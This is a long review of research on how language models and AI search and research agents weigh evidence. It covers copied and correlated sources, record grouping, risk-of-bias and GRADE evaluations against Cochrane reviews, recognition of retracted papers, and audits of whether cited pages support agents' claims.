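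Real articles don't come with a stated correlation. In a smaller follow-up, the researchers withheld a, e and the correlation, and described the dependence only in words, at one of four levels. Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the original answer in 319 of 998 cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435. Both had done so every time before. The original answer depended on the withheld numbers, so a miss was not necessarily a mistake. The best models can evidently do the arithmetic, but they still face the harder task of estimating how far real reports depend on one another.

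### When one document becomes four

How a system lays out text can also change how often it counts a source. Many retrieval-augmented systems split long documents into passages, so the model may see one article as several items.

In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested how grouping text into records affects the answers of four small open models. They took four 40-word passages from one document and presented them either as a single record or as four records, with the same words in the same order. Splitting the document into four records raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Combining passages from four different sources into one record lowered the probability by 9 to 32 points. The models responded to the number of records, whether or not it matched the number of sources.

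Four records also have more headings and identifiers than one, and these alone may influence a model. When Liu and colleagues gave both versions the same number of slots, headings and tokens, the effects shrank to between 0.6 and 13 points. The effects stayed in the same direction in all 16 comparisons, though four were too uncertain to rule out no effect.

Another test used four texts of different genres that all restated the same marketing brief for a fictional product. Presenting them as separate records instead of one combined record increased their influence by 27 points in Phi-4-mini and 18 in Qwen3-8B, but reduced it by 4 in Mistral-7B. When the four texts described independent product tests, the result for Qwen3-8B depended heavily on their order. Separate records increased their influence by 41 points in the original order but reduced it by 50 in the reverse order. Averaging the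 two orders would hide most of this effect, because the two changes nearly cancel.

Liu and colleagues recommend grouping texts by evidence root before the model reads them, so that each group counts once however many pages it fills. But they prove that no rule can always recover the groups from the text alone if the same text could have come from different sources. For instance, two articles that both quote "a senior official" may rely on one official or on two.

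Detection works well for some kinds of copying and badly for others. Metales and colleagues' text-matching method found 92% of reprints with light edits but none of the articles that three language models had reworded. A second method, which checks whether the later article contains new names, numbers or other specific details, caught 91% of the rewrites by phi4. It caught only 17% of ordinary news articles that shared a source with an earlier one, because journalists usually add details of their own.

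Grouping reports can still reduce how many false claims a model accepts. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into a stream of 15,084 real articles and used both detectors to give phi4 only one report from each detected group. Phi4 then accepted 9% of the false claims that spread by copying, down from between 57% and 67% when it was given every report. The share of true claims it accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points.

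### How a single model can make both errors

A model does not start from nothing when it reads a report. It usually has some opinion about the answer, and Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how models combine that opinion with new evidence. They ran more than ten million trials with twelve models. In one kind of trial, the model had to work out 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, while a calculator reported 137. The results fit a modified form of Bayes' rule:

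new odds = (old odds)^w × strength of the evidence

In Bayes' rule, the weight on prior probabilities, w, is 1. In the arithmetic trials, w was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models for which the researchers measured it, so these models gave too little weight to their prior probabilities.

Suppose that three reports arrive, each with a strength of 4, and that the formula applies after each one with w at 0.4. If the odds start even, the first report raises them to 4 to 1, the second to 4^0.4 × 4, or about 7 to 1, and the third to about 8.7 to 1, a probability of 90%. The correct probability is 80% if the reports are copies and 98.5% if they are independent. A model that followed the formula without checking which they were would therefore give copies too much weight and independent reports too little.

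Kawada and Kellis found that the combined effect of repeated evidence is smaller than the sum of the individual effects, and that the order of the evidence matters, as the formula predicts. A diminishing response to repetition therefore doesn't prove that a model has detected copying. An experiment can show that only by comparing the model's response to copies with its response to the same number of independent reports.

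They also found that models are more easily persuaded of errors they were already likely to make. This is partly reasonable, because equally strong evidence should leave a plausible answer more probable than an implausible one. But if a model learned a false claim from web pages during training and then finds the same pages in a search, its memory and the search results come from the same source. Treating them as separate evidence would be double counting, even if the search returned only one page.

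The same evidence can help a weak model and harm a strong one, because a strong model that defers gives up more correct answers. Models can also adopt answers that they can identify as wrong. In a set of logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the proposed answers that they had correctly rejected when the researchers asked about them separately.

### Human correlation neglect

People also double count information that reports share, an error economists call correlation neglect. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) found it in many of their participants, though the size of the error varied widely. They measured it on a scale where 0 means allowing fully for the shared information and 1 means ignoring the overlap. The median was 0.68 for people who received correlated signals and 0.05 for those who received uncorrelated ones. When higher stakes nearly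 doubled average earnings, the median for correlated signals was still 0.65. It fell to 0 in a simpler version of the task, so most people could correct for the overlap when the problem was easy enough.

Like the models of Zhang and colleagues, people can recognise that independence matters without acting on it. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, found that people were as confident in a conclusion when all the reports relied on one primary source as when they relied on several, even just after saying that agreement between independent sources was more believable. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, however, participants on a mock social media site treated repeated and independent sources alike when they had seen only a few claims, but gave independent sources more weight as the number of claims grew.

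Hossain and Okui's *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation* (2019) reports the closest human parallel to the results of Shao and colleagues. Participants saw ten forecasts of a company's earnings, knew exactly how the forecasts were produced, and had to deal with some that shared part of their error. They gave those forecasts too much weight, as expected, when the shared part made up about 94% of the variance, but too little when it made up about 6%. Hossain and Okui explain both results by adding a second bias, overprecision, which means treating information as more exact than it is. People with this bias underestimate how much averaging several forecasts reduces error, so they give too little weight to forecasts that are nearly independent.

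A remedy for over-counting can cause under-counting in a model that was already weighing the reports correctly, as it did in Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Developers therefore need to know which error, if any, their system makes, which can differ even between models from the same company, as it does for GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Shao and colleagues propose a check that doesn't require knowing the true correlation. The developer runs the system on questions with known outcomes, with and without the count-once instruction, and keeps the instruction only if it improves the Brier score enough to justify its cost.

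## Tests against expert judgments of medical evidence

Testing how well a system weighs evidence requires questions with known answers, and medicine has an unusually large supply. Cochrane reviewers report which studies they used, what they concluded about each outcome and how they rated the evidence, so researchers can give a model the same studies and compare its answers with the reviewers'. A match shows only that the model agrees with experts, who may be wrong. Trained raters often disagree about bias, and GRADE ratings have been poor predictors of which estimates hold up in later research.

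### Reaching the conclusions of Cochrane reviews

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, built a test called MedEvidence from 100 Cochrane reviews. Three annotators turned individual findings into 284 questions about whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. One question, on preventing strokes, compares a device implanted through a catheter with medical therapy.

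The model reads the studies behind the finding (three articles in the stroke example) but not the review itself. It then chooses one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. "Uncertain effect" means the reviewers analysed the data but could not reach a definite conclusion. "Insufficient data" means the studies did not provide enough data to analyse.

The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers' answer on 62.4% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 did on 60.4%. Both models are long out of date, so these scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do. Extra training on medical texts did not improve accuracy and usually lowered it. Models that reason at length before answering were not consistently more accurate either.

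The models' accuracy rose steadily with the certainty rating that the Cochrane reviewers had given the evidence. It was lowest on questions where the right answer was "uncertain effect", for which the models often chose a definite answer that looked plausible. Polzak and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the model to summarise each study's design and population and to grade the evidence, but the pattern remained. They conclude that the models lack scepticism towards low-quality findings.

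That may be true, but the models saw fewer details that could prompt scepticism than the reviewers did. Polzak and colleagues could supply the full text of only 114 of the 329 articles, and used abstracts for the rest. An abstract rarely explains how the researchers concealed the treatment assignments or whether anyone had validated the measuring scale. The two findings about weak evidence may also be largely the same finding, since reviewers who rate evidence Very low often call the effect uncertain.

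DeepSeek V3 answered 92% of questions correctly when all the studies agreed with the review's conclusion, and 41% when none did. The researchers counted a study as agreeing if DeepSeek V3 reached the review's answer from that study alone. The 92% therefore mostly shows that a model that gets the right answer from each study separately also gets it from all of them together.

The 41% score covers harder cases, in which the model had to reach a conclusion that it had not drawn from any single study. The score does not separate cases that require pooling trials, which can show an effect that each trial was too small to show alone, from cases that require recognising that several positive trials are all too flawed to trust.

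### Agreement on risk of bias

MedEvidence tests only the final conclusion. Other researchers have tested one of the judgments behind it by having models apply RoB 2, Cochrane's tool for assessing bias in randomised trials. The three main studies came out in 2026, but the models' ratings date from December 2024 to May 2025, so these studies too tested models that are now old.

Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, drew one trial at random from each of 50 meta-analyses. They compared three sets of risk-of-bias ratings for these trials: those published in the meta-analyses, those of their own panel of three reviewers, who had not seen the published ratings, and those of OpenAI's o3. The model received the full article and a prompt based on the RoB 2 guidance, and could search the web.

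The table shows agreement on the overall rating. Kappa is weighted here, so a disagreement between "low risk" and "high risk" counts more than one between "low risk" and "some concerns".

| Raters compared | Same rating | Weighted kappa (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the panel with each other | 70% | 0.56 |
| Panel and published ratings | 54% | 0.36 (0.15 to 0.55) |
| o3 and panel | 46% | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.43) |
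| o3 and published ratings | 36% | 0.14 (−0.04 to 0.30) |

The model agreed less with either group of people than the two groups agreed with each other. With only 50 trials, though, the difference between 0.23 and 0.36 could be due to chance. In three of the five domains (missing data, measurement of the outcome and selection of the reported result), o3 agreed with the panel more than the published ratings did. It did worst on deviations from the intended treatment (kappa of 0.03 with the panel), a domain that human raters have also found very hard to agree on.

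The model was also stricter, rating 34% of the trials high-risk, compared with 22% for the panel and 12% for the published ratings. It flagged five of the eleven trials that the panel considered high-risk and twelve that the panel did not. A false alarm in one domain is enough to make RoB 2's overall rating high-risk. But strictness is not always a mistake. The panel was also stricter than the published ratings, and Gandhi and colleagues note that optimism or conflicts of interest may influence review authors.

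Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, found even less agreement. They had four models rate 100 trials from meta-analyses in leading medical journals. Agreement with the published overall ratings, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.06 for o3 to 0.13 for Gemini Flash 2.0. The range they cite for trained human raters, 0.15 to 0.20, is only slightly higher. When a model rated a trial high-risk, the published rating agreed only 31% to 50% of the time.

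Some of this disagreement is random. When Nyrhi and colleagues had each model rate the same trials again, its kappa with its own first ratings was only 0.34 to 0.52. Missing information seems to matter less. The models failed to find the trials' public protocols, which reviewers use to check for selective reporting, so the researchers filled in the published rating for that domain wherever there was no protocol. Overall agreement did not improve for o3 and rose only from 0.12 to 0.19 for DeepSeek V3.

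Lai, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, tested OpenAI's o3-mini on 29 trials from Cochrane reviews. The model matched 73% of the reviewers' domain ratings in a first run and 76% in a second, after the researchers merged "some concerns" with "high risk". A program that always answered "low risk" would have matched 79%, because the reviewers had rated the risk low in 114 of the 145 cases.

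Two of the researchers compared the model's reasons with the reviewers' for each of 74 mismatches. In 55, the model had extracted the same facts as the reviewers but reached a different conclusion. In the other 19, it had extracted different facts from the article.

Newer models seem to have a similar weakness. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) compares how ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and people completed STROBE, a checklist of what a report of an observational study should contain. The models agreed perfectly with the human reviewers on standard formatting items, but less well on complex items about method. STROBE is an easier test than RoB 2 because it requires judging whether an article describes something, not whether the researchers did it well.

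The reference ratings can also be wrong. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, three experienced reviewers rated 46 trials and settled their differences by consensus, but their ratings differed significantly from Cochrane's. Lai and colleagues found an apparent typing error in one trial's Cochrane ratings. Correcting it lowered the model's accuracy on one domain in the second run, because the model's rating happened to match the error.

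### Grading a claim without its studies

Risk of bias is only one of the five reasons why GRADE reviewers rate evidence down. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) tested whether models can state an overall grade and whether a grade can be read from their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text. Earlier research had found that activations can show whether a statement is true even when the model's answers do not reliably show it.

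The study used 22 open-weight models and 20,611 short medical claims, each graded high, moderate, low or very low. For each model, Tayebi Arasteh trained a linear estimator on 14,425 of the claims and tested it on 3,093 others. The estimator predicts the grade from a weighted sum of the model's activations. Tayebi Arasteh also asked each model, in a separate request, to state the grade.

Median accuracy was 47% for the estimators and 22% for the stated grades, while random guessing among four grades would score 25%. Six models gave no usable grades. Showing the models eight graded examples made no real difference. The stated grades barely correlated with the true ones.

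A program that always answered "low" would have scored 49%, slightly more than the typical estimator, because 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims were graded low. The estimators' accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the models know how strong the evidence is and fail to report it. The estimators' ability to rank claims is better evidence that they picked up something. Given one claim with a certain grade and one without it, an estimator gave the first a higher score for that grade about 72% of the time, averaged over the four grades, compared with 50% by chance.

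They mostly picked up wording. A simple classifier that used only the words and letter sequences in the claims reached 79% on the same measure, and adding the activations made it worse. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had the most readable activations, which would be surprising if the signal reflected an understanding of medical evidence.

The signal also did not transfer between grading frameworks. The claims came from three frameworks: the grades of a US task force on preventive care, the grades of another on community health programmes, and quality bands for individual trials. Estimators trained on two of these and tested on the third scored 52%, no better than chance. An estimator that had learned to recognise strong evidence in general should have done better than chance.

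The labels are also a problem. About 96% of the graded claims came from Trialstreamer, an automatically maintained database of trial reports. Software had scored each trial's risk of bias, and Tayebi Arasteh divided the trials into top, middle and bottom bands, labelled moderate, low and very low. These labels are not GRADE ratings. The models also saw only a short claim, such as that a drug lowers blood pressure, and nobody could tell from that whether the trial behind it belongs in the middle or bottom band.

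The comparison was also uneven, since the estimator learned from thousands of graded claims and the model saw at most eight. The 22% therefore shows only that a user who asks one of these models how strong the evidence for a claim is, without supplying the studies, should ignore the answer. It does not show that models are bad at grading studies they can read. Tayebi Arasteh suggests using the estimator to flag weakly supported claims for human review, but a plain text classifier does this about as well.

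### Several papers from one trial

Cochrane reviewers count a trial once, however many papers report on it. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do the same.

One of their cases concerns erenumab, a drug that prevents migraines. The model starts with the main report of the STRIVE trial. The new evidence is either a later analysis of STRIVE or the main report of ARISE, a separate trial. In a recognition task, the model sees both new papers and must identify which comes from an independent study. In a separate request, it sees only one of them, judges the evidence as a whole, and marks whether the new paper provides independent corroboration.

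GPT-5.5 picked the independent trial in all ten attempts, but it marked the later STRIVE paper as independent corroboration in all five attempts at the second task. The results were identical in two other cases, one on asthma and one on kidney disease. The open models Qwen3-4B and Ministral 3 8B made the same error in some of the cases where they had passed the recognition task. This gap between the two tasks resembles the one Zhang and colleagues found for track records.

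GPT-5.5 never credited an exact copy as new evidence in 45 attempts. In six other cases, it ignored positive results outside the scope of the claim and took contradictory results into account. However, it made mistakes when a paper had a different title and different findings but came from a trial it had already counted.

The recognition task is easier in one respect, because the model is told that independence is the issue and is given a contrast. In the second task, independence is one of several things to assess. The model may therefore make the error because it doesn't consider independence unprompted, and a prompt that asks about it should help.

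Krishna and colleagues used two further cases, on HIV treatment and lung cancer, and added trial identifiers and an instruction to combine reports by trial. GPT-5.5 over-credited the same-trial paper in four of five attempts in each case without these additions, and in none with them. It still credited the independent trial every time. Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B over-credited the same-trial paper in all five attempts even with the instruction. A research agent could often find the identifiers itself.

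The main finding rests on only three cases, which the researchers selected, because the repeated attempts used the same input. They also measured whether the model marked a paper as independent, not whether the model's conclusion became too confident. A later paper can legitimately change a conclusion, for instance by reporting side effects that appeared only after several years. Overconfidence is a greater danger when a system pools results, because counting the same patients twice makes an estimate look more precise than it is.

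### Retracted papers

A retraction should be the easiest warning to act on, because anyone can look it up without judging the study's methods. But a system that relies on its memory, or on a copy of the paper made before the retraction, may miss it.

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested whether three open-weight models could recognize retracted articles from memory, without web access. The models saw the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles that had attracted a lot of attention online. Journals had retracted all of them at least nine months before the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 29 (18%) as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 25 and DeepSeek R1 70B 19.

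Even when the models correctly identified a retraction, their explanations were often wrong. The models mostly recognised the same articles, so they had evidently learned something about these retractions in training. When they answered "no", their explanation was often that the abstract did not mention a retraction, which suggests that they relied on the text in the prompt rather than on what they had learned in training. Asking explicitly about prior knowledge might work better.

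When given the titles and abstracts of articles that were still valid, the models wrongly reported a retraction in only 28 of almost 49,000 answers. But the same models were no good at finding retraction-worthy mistakes by reading, because they flagged too many articles to help a reader tell which ones to trust. When asked whether full articles contained "clear errors" of method, GPT OSS answered yes for 58% to 95% of them, depending on the journal, and Gemma 3 for at least 97%.

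Chatbots can mistake valid papers for retracted ones much more often when the author has many retractions. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes how Konradin Metze and colleagues tested 21 chatbots. Their list included 50 retracted and 50 valid papers by Joachim Boldt, the researcher with the most retractions, and papers by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers and about 4.5% of the papers by the other J. Boldts.

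A chatbot can reasonably trust a paper less if its author has had many others retracted. But if it reports that the paper itself has been retracted when it hasn't been, it is making a false statement about a fact it could have checked.

A model may also recognise retractions when asked about them but not mention them otherwise. Retraction Watch describes an earlier study in which Thelwall and colleagues had ChatGPT evaluate 217 articles 30 times each. All the articles had been retracted or had other published concerns, but ChatGPT didn't mention this in any of its 6,510 reports.

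Web access helps only partly. In mid-2025, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues asked nine free AI tools five questions about each of 15 retracted articles (*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, 2026). They asked for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the retracted article, then whether and why the journal had retracted it. The best tool, ChatGPT 5, answered all five questions correctly for eight of the 15 articles. The three tools designed for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did so for none.

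Requiring five correct answers is a demanding standard, but the results for the first two questions alone are also worrying. SciSpace included the retracted article without a warning for eight of the 15 topics, and Microsoft Copilot, the best tool on this measure, did so for two. The sample included the ten most cited retracted articles, which a search is especially likely to return.

A tool may rarely use retracted papers even if it cannot recognise them. *AI misuse of retracted literature* reports how three chatbots answered one question about each of 93 retracted papers on stem cells. ChatGPT based 74 of its answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53 and DeepSeek based one. But ChatGPT was also the best at finding the paper a question was about, so DeepSeek may have failed to find most of them.

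The search tools Scopus AI and Web of Science Research Assistant exclude retracted papers before the model reads anything, according to Aaron Tay's *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*. Tay suspects that other tools, including SciSpace and Elicit, rank these papers so low that the model rarely sees them. If SciSpace does this, Labenbacher and colleagues' results show that it often fails. Excluding retracted papers is more dependable, but a user who asks about one may then get no warning that it was retracted.

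### The official position on AI in reviews

Cochrane's current position on AI dates from November 2025 and is shared with the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which publish reviews on social policy, health care and the environment. Review authors may use AI if they can show that it will not compromise the review's rigour or integrity (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025, *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis*). People must oversee its use, and the authors remain responsible for the result.

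Authors must report any AI that makes or suggests a judgment, including when it is used to choose eligible studies, extract data, assess risk of bias, or rate certainty with GRADE. They should name the tool, its version and the date, explain what they used it for, give evidence that it is suitable, and disclose its limitations and any interest they have in it. They generally don't need to report using AI to correct spelling or grammar.

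The statement sets no minimum accuracy and approves no particular tools. Review authors have to weigh the likely errors against the time saved and consider who will use the review. The statement suggests, for example, using AI to screen abstracts for rapid reviews. One person often does this screening alone, and a single screener wrongly excludes an estimated 13% of relevant studies. A model working as a second screener could catch some of them. Cochrane's Rapid Reviews Methods Group has its own statement, *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews* (Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues, 2025).

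In March 2026, Cochrane issued more specific guidance on using AI at each stage of a review, according to Knowledgespeak's *Cochrane selects Laser AI and Nested Knowledge for evidence synthesis platform study*. Cochrane also chose those two tools from 48 submissions for a study of how they work in practice, but stressed that this was not an endorsement.

Using a model is harder to justify for RoB 2 than for screening, because the published tests found low agreement and cover models that few authors would choose today. The joint statement advises authors who are unsure about a tool to pilot it on their own review. For RoB 2, a pilot should compare the model with at least two people who rate the same trials separately, because one person's ratings wouldn't be enough to tell whether the model disagrees with that person more than a colleague would.

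How people oversee the model also matters. The review *Induction agents for emergency tracheal intubation in critically ill adults* used Claude Opus 4.6 to extract the data, and at least two investigators checked each extraction against the original paper. A model also drafted the risk-of-bias ratings, which one investigator reviewed. Checking a number against a paper is straightforward, but a drafted judgment may influence the person reviewing it. Reviewers who want the model as an independent second rater should record their own ratings before they see the draft.

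## Audits of search and research agents in use

In the tests described so far, researchers chose the documents. Search products and research agents find their own, and they give users an answer with links to its sources. A linked page may not support the claim it is cited for, or it may support the claim but be unreliable. For example, a vitamin seller's blog can fully support the sentence "vitamin D prevents colds" but be very weak evidence that the sentence is true.

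Most audits check only whether the cited page supports the claim, because that only requires comparing two texts. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in existing benchmarks for research agents. It points out that a report can be wrong even when every citation is accurate, because the cited pages are unreliable or out of date. Broader quality scores can miss this too. *DREAM* tested 20 questions whose answers change quickly, such as whether TikTok is legal in the United States, using one set of reports with information up to December 2025 and another that simulated a cutoff in January 2025. An existing benchmark's comprehensiveness score was 50.02 for the current reports and 50.04 for the outdated ones.

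### Whether the cited page supports the claim

*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine public search and research tools on 303 questions in August 2025. Of these, 168 were debate questions, such as why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels. The other 135 came from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine.

For each answer, the researchers built two grids, with a row for every statement and a column for every source the tool listed. One grid records which sources each statement cites. In the other, a language model marks which sources actually support the statement. Comparing the two gives

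citation accuracy = citations whose source supports the statement / all citations

GPT-5's deep research mode did best, with a citation accuracy of 79% and 12.5% of its relevant statements unsupported by any source it listed. In GPT-5's ordinary web search mode, citation accuracy was 31% and 59% of relevant statements were unsupported, so accuracy depended heavily on the product built around the model. Long source lists did not guarantee support. YouChat's deep research mode listed an average of 57 sources per answer but left two-thirds of them uncited, and 75% of its relevant statements were unsupported.

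The exact figures are less reliable than the overall findings. The judging model's decisions about support correlated only moderately with those of human annotators (0.62). The paper gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3% in one place and 50.3% in another. It also reports that 97.5% of the relevant statements from Perplexity's deep research mode had no support, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that 58% of the same tool's citations were accurate.

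*DeepTRACE* also measures whether answers to debate questions present both sides. The deep research modes gave only one side on 55% to 95% of these questions. A leading question can produce a one-sided search, and an agent cannot weigh opposing evidence that it never retrieves.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents. It checked whether each cited link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether the page supported the specific facts in the sentence. For each of the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page. But the share of citations that supported the facts ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who opens a link and sees a page on the right topic may therefore wrongly assume that it supports the claim.

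In the same study, searching more appeared to make citations worse. As the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that passed the factual check fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models had too much information to combine accurately.

But the evidence for this is thin. At two tool calls, the percentages could come from as few as 14 citations for GPT-5.4 and five for Claude. The scoring software also applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. If longer searches lead to longer passages, this rule alone would lower the scores.

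### Which sites agents cite

In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) checked whether cited pages supported the models' claims and what kinds of sites the pages came from. They took 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, where users answer each other's questions. They chose communities on subjects such as medicine, law and programming, where companies have a commercial interest in the answers. In March and April 2026, they put the questions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity, and analysed 761,495 citations.

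Blogs and social media accounted for 29% of the citations, company sites for 21%, official institutions for 18% and research for 9%. The real share of blogs, social media and forums is probably higher, because the researchers could not retrieve the pages for 37% of all citations, and such sites were especially likely to block their software.

Other audits found different mixes of sources. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compares OpenAI's search model with Google's ordinary results and its AI Overviews. The OpenAI model took 27% of its citations from encyclopaedias and other reference sites, compared with about 10% for both Google systems, which used more material from users and online communities. In *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026), which covers 160,860 citations, news media accounted for 29% and company sites for 13%. The audits used different questions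 and site categories, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

A site's category can also be misleading. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) examines the pages that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cited on politics, health and the environment, and estimates that AI had generated about 16% of them. Some of these pages were on government websites, mostly on earth.gov and PubMed Central. PubMed Central is a US government archive of journal articles, so an audit that sorts pages by domain may count an article there as an official source, even though the government did not write it.

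Seo and colleagues judged whether a site was suitable using a table that scores each combination of subject and site type from 1 to 5. A citation that scores 1 or 2 counts as unsuitable. A forum, for example, scores 5 for a programming question and 1 for a medical one. Panels of specialists rated the combinations independently and largely agreed with the table.

By this standard, 27% of citations pointed to an unsuitable kind of site, as did 38% of those in high-stakes subjects such as medicine, law and finance. 31% of citations misrepresented the page. The two problems mostly occurred in different citations. About 20% of all citations failed only because of the kind of site, so an audit that checked only whether the page supported the claim would have passed them.

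The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Only 8% of GPT-5's citations came from unsuitable sites, compared with 30% of Claude Haiku's, but GPT-5 misrepresented 42% of the pages it cited, compared with 12% for Claude Haiku.

A table that scores sources by site type measures their authority, which is an imperfect clue to reliability. It gives every research paper on a subject the same score, regardless of the quality of the trial behind it. It also doesn't account for the claim a page is cited to support. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test for AI systems that write investment reports, puts companies' investor-relations pages on its high-trust list, along with Reuters and the American securities regulator, and puts X and Seeking Alpha on its low-trust list. Trusting a company's own page makes sense for a claim about last quarter's revenue, but the page is a poor source on whether the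 company's next product will succeed.

### Judging the page itself

In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 3,996 pages that 12 systems returned for 100 questions, and had a language model score each page on eight scales. These include factual accuracy, neutrality, whether a named author is accountable, and the site's reputation. Another scale, for layout and advertising, concerns a reader's convenience more than credibility.

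GPT-5 scored highest, with 89 out of 100. The other AI systems scored between 78 and 83, and the top five results from an ordinary Google search scored 80. Most of the AI systems therefore cited pages about as good as those a user would find by searching. The scores depend on a model that the researchers calibrated on only 45 pages graded by people. One of the researchers works for the company behind Gensee, a search tool that came third.

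These scores do not show whether a model can recognise a weak source, since a system may cite good pages simply because its search engine returns them. *RAGCap-Bench* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability directly with multiple-choice questions built from the logs of research agents. In one group of questions, the model must pick out the less credible sources from several.

Qwen3-32B, the best model, chose exactly the right set 40% of the time, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each did so 35% of the time. With partial credit for nearly correct sets, all three scored above 80%. Judging by the results, this group seems to have only about 20 questions. If so, 35% is seven correct answers, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 59%. The questions are also harder than those a model would usually face, because Lin and colleagues discarded any that all their models answered the same way.

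Lin and colleagues examined the models' reasoning and found that the models often accepted a page because its content looked informative, even when its origin was questionable. Wan and colleagues found the same preference for relevant content in 2024. The models were better at recognising when search results contained nothing useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to answer in 95% of such cases and GPT-5.5 in 70%.

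GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are among the newest models in these audits, and their developers have since released stronger ones. GPT-6 Sol consistently used track records in Zhang and colleagues' invented cases, which is a reason to expect improvement, though the cases gave it those records.

### A test with six layers

An audit that judges citations one at a time cannot detect that three good pages are copies of one another, or that a fourth page contradicts them. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for these problems. The judge receives the question, all the documents the agent retrieved, the answer and its citations. It works through six layers and stops at the first one the answer fails.

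The researchers applied the test to 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. Tencent's checker had marked every answer correct.

| Layer | What the answer must do | Answers that failed here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Citation | Cite an existing document on the right topic for its central claim | 23 |
| 2. Several sources | Cite at least two documents that support the claim | 4 |
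| 3. Independence | Rest on at least two separate evidence roots | 85 |
| 4. Conflict | Notice any substantive disagreement among the documents | 32 |
| 5. Attribution or consensus | If the sources conflict, say which source takes which position; if they agree, state the consensus without exaggerating or weakening it | 25 |
| 6. Weighing | Take account of the sources' authority, date and internal consistency | 2 |
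| Passed every layer | | 85 |

Only a third of these correct answers passed every layer, and another third cited several pages that all derived from one original source. A system that rewards correct answers would treat the two groups alike, even if it also required accurate citations.

The assistant did worst when its sources disagreed. Of the 144 answers that reached the fourth layer, 54 had conflicting sources. The assistant ignored the conflict in 32 of them, mentioned it without properly attributing the positions in 16, weighed the sources badly in one, and passed in five. The true number of missed conflicts may be higher, because the judge did not look for conflicts in the 112 answers that had already failed.

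Few answers reached the sixth layer with a conflict to settle, so the audit provides almost no evidence of how well the assistant weighs sources. The standard at that layer is also fairly crude. Under the instructions, the judge ranks official documents above research institutes, then credible media, companies and personal blogs. The judge must also consider the type of evidence a source offers, and pass an answer if the assistant acknowledges that the evidence is too weak to settle the conflict. But unlike a GRADE reviewer, the judge doesn't have to assess how a study was done.

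An answer that fails at a later layer is not always better than one that fails earlier. An answer about the November payroll figure that cites only the Bureau of Labor Statistics' release fails at the second layer, while one that cites five news stories about the release reaches the third. Yet the release is the better citation, including by the standard of the American intelligence directive on sourcing. No honest answer could pass the third layer, because there is only one survey. Zhao and colleagues recognise that the available documents can limit an answer in this way. For some of the 85 answers that failed on independence, there may have been no second evidence root.

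*DeepTRACE* penalises some of the behaviour that this test requires. One of its measures is the share of listed sources needed to support the statements in the answer. A second source that independently confirms a statement counts as unnecessary and lowers the score. Improving a product's score on one audit could therefore lower its score on the other.

The 256 answers are mainly in Chinese and come from one service, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. When Zhao and colleagues gave the same questions and documents to other models, a larger share of answers failed within the first three layers: 52% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 70% for Qwen3-8B and 84% for GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 44% for Yuanbao. Unlike Yuanbao's, these answers had not passed a check for correctness, so the comparison is uneven.

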